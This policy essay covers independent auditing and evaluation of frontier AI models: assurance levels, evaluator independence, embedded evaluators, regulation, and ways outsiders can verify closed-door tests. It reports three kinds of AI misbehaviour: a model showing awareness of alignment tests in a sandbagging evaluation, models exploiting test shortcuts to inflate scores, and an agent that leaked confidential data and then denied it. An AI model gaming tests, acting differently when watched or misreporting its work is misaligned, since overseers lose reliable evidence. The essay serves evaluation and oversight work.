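In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an audit checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. Auditors use non-public information to examine the company's models and products, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and how it makes decisions. Audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

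The reason for looking at the whole company is that an accurate test of one model can still give the wrong impression:

- The developer may run a riskier version internally.
- It may loosen a filter after the test.
- A model that behaves well in a chat may cause harm once it is part of an agent with many tools.
- The public product may be secure while the weights are easy to steal.

The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test at OpenAI, is a good example of the first problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final model before release could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

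Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
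| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant for situations with almost no trust, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if investment began quickly.

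Their independence rules borrow heavily from financial auditing. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else must disclose any they own. Audit firms must keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between a developer and an auditor must wait before working on that developer's audit. Payment can't depend on the result, and from AAL-3 upwards it must come from someone other than the company. The company may correct factual errors in a draft. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

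An audit firm shouldn't depend on any single client for much of its income, but this rule is hard to follow in such a small industry. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. A firm that earned all its income from audits would need at least seven clients to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Only six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Audit firms could also take clients outside frontier AI.

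### Cost, staff and false assurance

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is about $200 million a year, so a $1 million audit would take 0.5% of it. The same audit could keep a small company from launching a product. Brundage and colleagues accept this and propose matching the level of the audit to the risk. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but add that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise. They also want nearly every frontier developer to take part, because otherwise careless companies would save money by skipping the audits that careful ones pay for.

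The shortage of staff is more serious. The same paper estimates that METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo perhaps 15 to 20. It proposes training academics, accrediting auditors at several levels, and pairing small specialist groups with big professional firms. But these firms probably already do business with AI developers, so hiring them may solve the staff shortage while making the tests less independent.

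The most worrying objection is that an audit could make an unsafe company look safe. Auditors can reduce a standard to a checklist, and companies can learn to satisfy the checklist. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors and still collapsed in scandal. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees honesty, which is much more than auditors promise.

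Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should give its assurance level and what it left out, and should lapse when the system changes significantly. They also want a non-profit body to inspect auditors and revoke their credentials, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. These measures would help against lazy auditors, but they can't make a weak test informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that a test's results reveal much beyond its specific settings.

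Holding auditors liable might make them more careful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, raises the possibility of liability for false assurance. But an evaluator with 20 employees could not survive a lawsuit over damage done by a product with a billion users, and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow good practice from liability, as long as this doesn't free both the auditor and the developer from it.

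### Who chooses, who pays and who can block publication

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. Suppose a competent auditor has an 80% chance of catching a serious flaw. A developer whose system has such a flaw then has a 20% chance of a clean report if it hires one auditor. If it quietly hires three and publishes only the best report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. A public register of every audit a developer commissions would remove most of this advantage.

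Confidential contracts make this kind of selection hard to notice. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The definition of confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, so a tester can't freely explain what it agreed to unless OpenAI discloses those terms. Another excerpt exempts results from the version of a model that the public can use, but the most important findings may concern a version without safeguards that is never released to the public.

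OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both reasons are legitimate, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports after such reviews. A fairer contract would let the developer remove specific secrets and correct errors, but not withhold a conclusion it dislikes.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator who wants to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessment organisations are small, which makes them more likely to become dependent on the companies they assess. A bad report could also be expensive for a developer now. Anthropic and OpenAI were both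 preparing to sell shares to the public when Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described them as trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. That month the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatures. It asks companies to use several evaluators who control what they write, explain what access they had, and have no other significant business with the company.

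Anthropic's first choice seems to break the last of these conditions. It picked the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and it pays Accenture directly. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies had a joint business group, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A critical report on Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money, and these would be a better test of the idea.

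OpenAI chose more independent organisations but gave them less freedom. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, all of them research groups that study AI models for safety risks. Mother Jones reports that Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI will pick the staff it can interview and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

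*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Four months is long enough for an AAL-2 audit, but auditors at that level should draw on their own evidence, which is harder when the company chooses who they hear from.

Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would make such disputes less likely.

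#### Advice from people who sell tests

Conflicts of interest also affect advice about testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose that their agenda recommends measures that could expand the market for the testing firm Irregular, including red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Three of the 12 authors work at Irregular, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop used to produce the rankings.

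To manage some authors' conflicts of interest, the paper went through RAND's peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour those authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is a good procedure, though not fully external, because four of the authors work at RAND. Readers can also use the published scores to check for themselves. Leaving auditing off the main list of cost-effective priorities looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to win business for a firm that sells audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has many authors who work for organisations that would carry out the audits or help to set their standards, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

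### The rules so far

The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that the second exemption could apply in many cases. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by the time Brundage and colleagues wrote.

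Britain has a plan to develop the AI assurance profession but doesn't require developers to use third-party evaluators. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance. It proposed an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The code and framework would be steps towards certifying or registering individual practitioners, which could eventually help buyers tell competent evaluators from bad ones.

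The American commitment is voluntary too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies are to have under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify one method of testing.

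On 3 December the White House added deadlines to the AI accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

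The first deadline is also awkward because six companies are about to hire auditors of their own choosing. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which auditors don't depend financially on the companies they audit. They suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these alternatives work.

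### Proposals for American law

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Amodei also wants the law to put independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, quoted in the same article, would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

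Licensing would let a regulator remove bad evaluators, but it could reduce the already small supply of evaluators, and a government could refuse licences to its critics. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant to reduce the risk of governments shutting out critics. Several governments could appoint members of its board, and many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited auditor.

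Embedding puts evaluators inside the company, which a licence alone doesn't do. But people who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share its view of what is normal. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that developers make claims about safety, and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. This gives evaluators a clear task, but a developer could make only vague or easy claims, so evaluators would need the right to add their own.

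Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would rely on the government instead. Their 2025 bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would face steep daily fines.

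The bill would stop developers from refusing a test, but its threshold, a count of training operations, is less convincing. It misses the improvements that developers increasingly get by giving models more computing power when they run, and changing the definition would require a vote in Congress. The bill would also concentrate testing in one department, so the public would need some protection against officials who prefer to withhold the results.

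A law could combine the better parts of these plans. The government would require the tests and run those that depend on secret intelligence. A separate body would license private evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy, much like the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. Developers would still help evaluators understand their systems, but they couldn't pick friendlier evaluators.

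## How can outsiders check the result of a closed-door test?

Outsiders can't fully confirm a result without seeing the evidence, but they can partly check it even if the evaluator doesn't publish the whole test. For example, a second team can repeat the test, or the evaluator can release some of its logs. These checks work only if the evaluator reports how it ran the test, because the same model can get very different scores under different conditions.

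### What a report has to include

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing. If the claim is about what a model can do, they should use the set-up in which it performs best. If they are comparing models, they should keep conditions the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied one jailbreak throughout a long conversation.

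To interpret the result, a reader also needs to know:

- the exact version of the model;
- which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused;
- the harness, including the model's tools and how it kept track of earlier work;
- the budget for each attempt, in tokens, time and money;
- the number of attempts, and whether the model found out when an answer was wrong;
- how the evaluators scored the runs, and which ones they excluded.

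The version matters because a model can change without changing its name. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Excluding runs can change a result even more. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and removing those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Evaluators should also report whether they count such runs as failures or drop them entirely. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheated in 10 of those 50, its success rate is 40% if the 10 count as failures and 44% (40 of 90) if they are dropped.

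The token budget has a large effect on scores in hacking tests. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This is a relative gain, so a 59% improvement would take a model from an average of 10 steps of a 32-step attack to about 16. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

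UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even bigger effect on shorter hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing work that takes a human expert about 2 hours, and with 50 million tokens, work that takes about 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million could truthfully report that every model had failed.

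Reporting scores at several token budgets would help outsiders compare models. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, it gains about 5 points per doubling. A reader can then estimate its score at 10 million tokens and roughly compare it with a model tested at that budget, which a single score wouldn't allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range, because newer models gain more from large budgets.

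OpenAI has an interest in these rules, since outsiders test its models. It asks them to include at least one run in Codex. That is fair for measuring what its customers can do, but a comparison would be skewed if rival models didn't get equally suitable software. OpenAI also makes the recommended details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which could excuse leaving out almost anything. Most items on the list above can be disclosed without revealing test questions, so an evaluator who omits one should say so and give a reason.

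### Repeating the test

Suppose one team reports 50% success in 100 attempts, and a second team repeats the test 20 times. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.122

At the usual 95% level, the two results disagree only if they differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, or about 24 points. To show a disagreement, the second team would need 5 or fewer successes, or 15 or more. Even if the model's true success rate in the second team's set-up were only 30%, the team would have a 58% chance of getting more than 5 successes and missing the difference.

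A gap of about 14 points would be detectable with 100 attempts each, and a 10-point gap with about 192 each. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give less information about other tasks than one attempt at each of a hundred.

By the same reasoning, the two versions of Mythos Preview may not have differed much on The Last Ones. With ten attempts each, the gap would have to exceed 40 points to show a real difference, and it was 30. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

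Larger replications are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that testing nine models on the nine benchmarks of HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, cost about $40,000, and that an independent reproduction cost $46,000. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that can save evaluators some money by continuing tests where the result is uncertain and stopping them where it is precise enough.

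#### Singapore and South Korea

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have published one of the most useful replications. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 jobs, such as handling a refund, in which an agent might leak sensitive information even when nobody is attacking it. Each institute designed six of the jobs, then ran all 12 ten times on each of three models, using software it had built separately. The table gives the runs in which the agent met every criterion for correctness and safety.

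| Jobs designed by | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| South Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| South Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| South Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

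Five of these six pairs of scores are within 5 points of each other, although Baek and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to reproduce scores. The exception is Model B on Singapore's jobs, where the correctness scores differ by 23 points, more than chance would easily explain. Model B handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, so the institutes agreed on the safety result.

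Excluded runs explain some of the smaller gaps. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean jobs because they hit a length limit. If it had counted them as failures, its totals would have been 12, 20 and 10 out of 60, almost the same as South Korea's 12, 19 and 11.

The replication wasn't fully independent, because both institutes used the same fourth model to play the user and mark the runs. If that model consistently misread something, both sets of scores would be wrong in the same way. People checked about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the model's marking on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea. The paper doesn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

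#### The international network's exercise

Both institutes had already taken part in a larger exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. The other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and the UK. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

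For the fraud and leakage part, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent requests that led the agent to planted instructions or that it could easily carry out in an unsafe way. Model A did better in every language. Its pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% across languages, and Model B's ranged from 14% to 35%.

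These figures don't show how closely countries' results agree. Singapore ran the main test once per model and language, and the other institutes mostly marked different languages. A low score in one language could come from the agent, a poor translation or a strict marker. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English runs, but markers sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some chose "not applicable" more readily than others.

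Two language models also marked the runs. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Agreement was much higher in the later test by Singapore and South Korea, which used narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a password-like key. The clearer questions probably helped, though the later test also used different marking models.

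In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two public sets of puzzles. They agreed on a common baseline, then each changed different settings, so they learned more about the effects of the settings than about whether institutes get the same scores. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI later found large gains from bigger budgets with newer models, so a budget that is enough for one model may be far too small for another.

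Evaluators can also check a general finding without sharing any questions. UK AISI and the testing company Irregular each gave models bigger budgets on their own private hacking tasks, and both saw success rates rise. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one set of tasks, but it doesn't confirm either organisation's exact scores. UK AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate its scores precisely.

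### Releasing some of the transcripts

A transcript is the log of a run. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, according to UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Readers can use it to check whether a model earned its score.

Transcripts can also make a good score less reassuring. To see whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test, Apollo Research told it that doing well might lead to retraining or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. It could therefore behave differently outside a test.

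The log must include what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be false. Baek and colleagues describe a run in which an agent listed a company's confidential risk flags in a message to the customer they were about, then reported that it had not revealed them.

A small sample can easily miss rare problems. If a model cheated in 5% of runs, 20 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 36% chance of including no cheating, and a reader would need 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A sample hand-picked by the evaluator is much weaker evidence. Hacking transcripts may also contain working attacks, and once the evaluator removes them, readers may not be able to tell whether the attacks were genuine.

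CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators who can't release any transcripts publish the test's configuration and how they reviewed the logs. CAISI gives several AI reviewers the intended solution and examples of cheating, then combines their judgements. Publishing a method like this lets outsiders judge how carefully the evaluator looked for cheating, but they still have to trust the findings it reports.

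### Fixing the test in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or write a different file that produces it. An evaluator can publish the hash of a secret document now and release the document later. Anyone can then check whether the document matches the hash.

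In April 2026, Anthropic published 56-character hashes for reports on unfixed software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It promised to release the reports after the flaws were fixed. If the released reports match the hashes, readers will know that Anthropic had written them by April, but the hashes can't show that the flaws were real or serious.

Anthropic used hashes for findings, and an evaluator could also use one for a test plan. Before the first run, it would publish the hash of a file containing the questions, scoring program, budget, number of attempts and rules for excluding runs. A reviewer who later saw the file could use the hash to confirm that the evaluator hadn't rewritten the rules to suit the result. The reviewer would still have to check that the plan was sound and that the evaluator had followed it.

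An evaluator could cheat by publishing hashes of five plans and later revealing only the one that gave the result it wanted. Evaluators should therefore say how many tests they have planned and set a date for opening every file, if only to a reviewer. They should also add a long random string to short files before hashing them. Otherwise, if a file contained only a percentage, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match.

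Hashes can also make transcript samples more trustworthy. The evaluator would publish a hash of each transcript, then use a public lottery draw to choose which ones to release. The evaluator could no longer pick flattering transcripts or edit them after the draw, although it could still have left some runs out of the original set.

### Showing the evidence to a reviewer, or publishing it later

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone who reads the full version can confirm that the public one matches the evidence and that the redactions don't hide an embarrassing result. If the test is classified, that reader would need a security clearance. To check whether another run would give the same score, the reader would have to repeat some of the test, perhaps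 in a secure enclave.

The public also has to trust the reviewer. It would help if the reviewer signed a public answer to a specific question, such as "Does the full report contain anything that would change a reader's conclusion?" If readers learn only that someone reviewed the report, they can't tell what the reviewer checked or found.

Delayed publication eventually lets everyone check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the usual practice for software flaws is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic had six outside security firms assess some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software, and assessed a few itself. Of the 1,752 assessed, all of which the model had rated high or critical, the reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

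Anthropic used the 62.4% to project that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 such flaws on the model's full list would be serious. That projection holds only if the 1,752 were typical of the rest. Outsiders couldn't yet check much of the list themselves, because by 22 May maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

With a test of hacking ability, there is no repair to wait for before publishing the details, so the evaluator would need to set a publication date in advance. Otherwise, it could keep postponing. By then the model may be out of date, and the details too late to help someone decide whether to use it. They will still show whether the evaluator's earlier summary was accurate, which helps readers judge how much to trust its next one.

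### Accrediting the evaluators

Most readers will never examine a transcript or a hash, so they need another reason to trust an unfamiliar evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accrediting evaluators, with separate endorsements for specialties. For example, an evaluator qualified to test chatbots for harmful advice wouldn't automatically be qualified to test attacks on a company network.

Accreditation can show that an evaluator has suitable staff and procedures, but not that a particular score is right. Singapore and South Korea have experienced government testers, yet they scored the same model at 58% and 35% on the same jobs.

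An accrediting body could also test the evaluators by sending several of them the same model with a hidden flaw and publishing which ones found it. Medical laboratories are tested in a similar way, with samples whose contents only the sender knows. Failing the test would reveal a weakness that an inspection of the evaluator's paperwork might miss, though an evaluator that passed might still not be able to find an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

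### Can a summary be honest if the evidence is secret?

A summary of a closed-door test can avoid misleading outsiders if the evaluator limits its claims to what it tested, includes the unfavourable results and says what it has left out. UK AISI does some of this when it reports the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new ones are comparable, and warns that this limit leads to underestimates of what they can do. Without that warning, the same figures would be accurate but misleading.

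Honest evaluators also make mistakes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of the network's tests, reports that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model F's accuracy and hardly affected Model E. In the full report by Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse and Model F was unaffected. Anyone can find this contradiction because both documents are public. If the full report had been secret, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt the summary.
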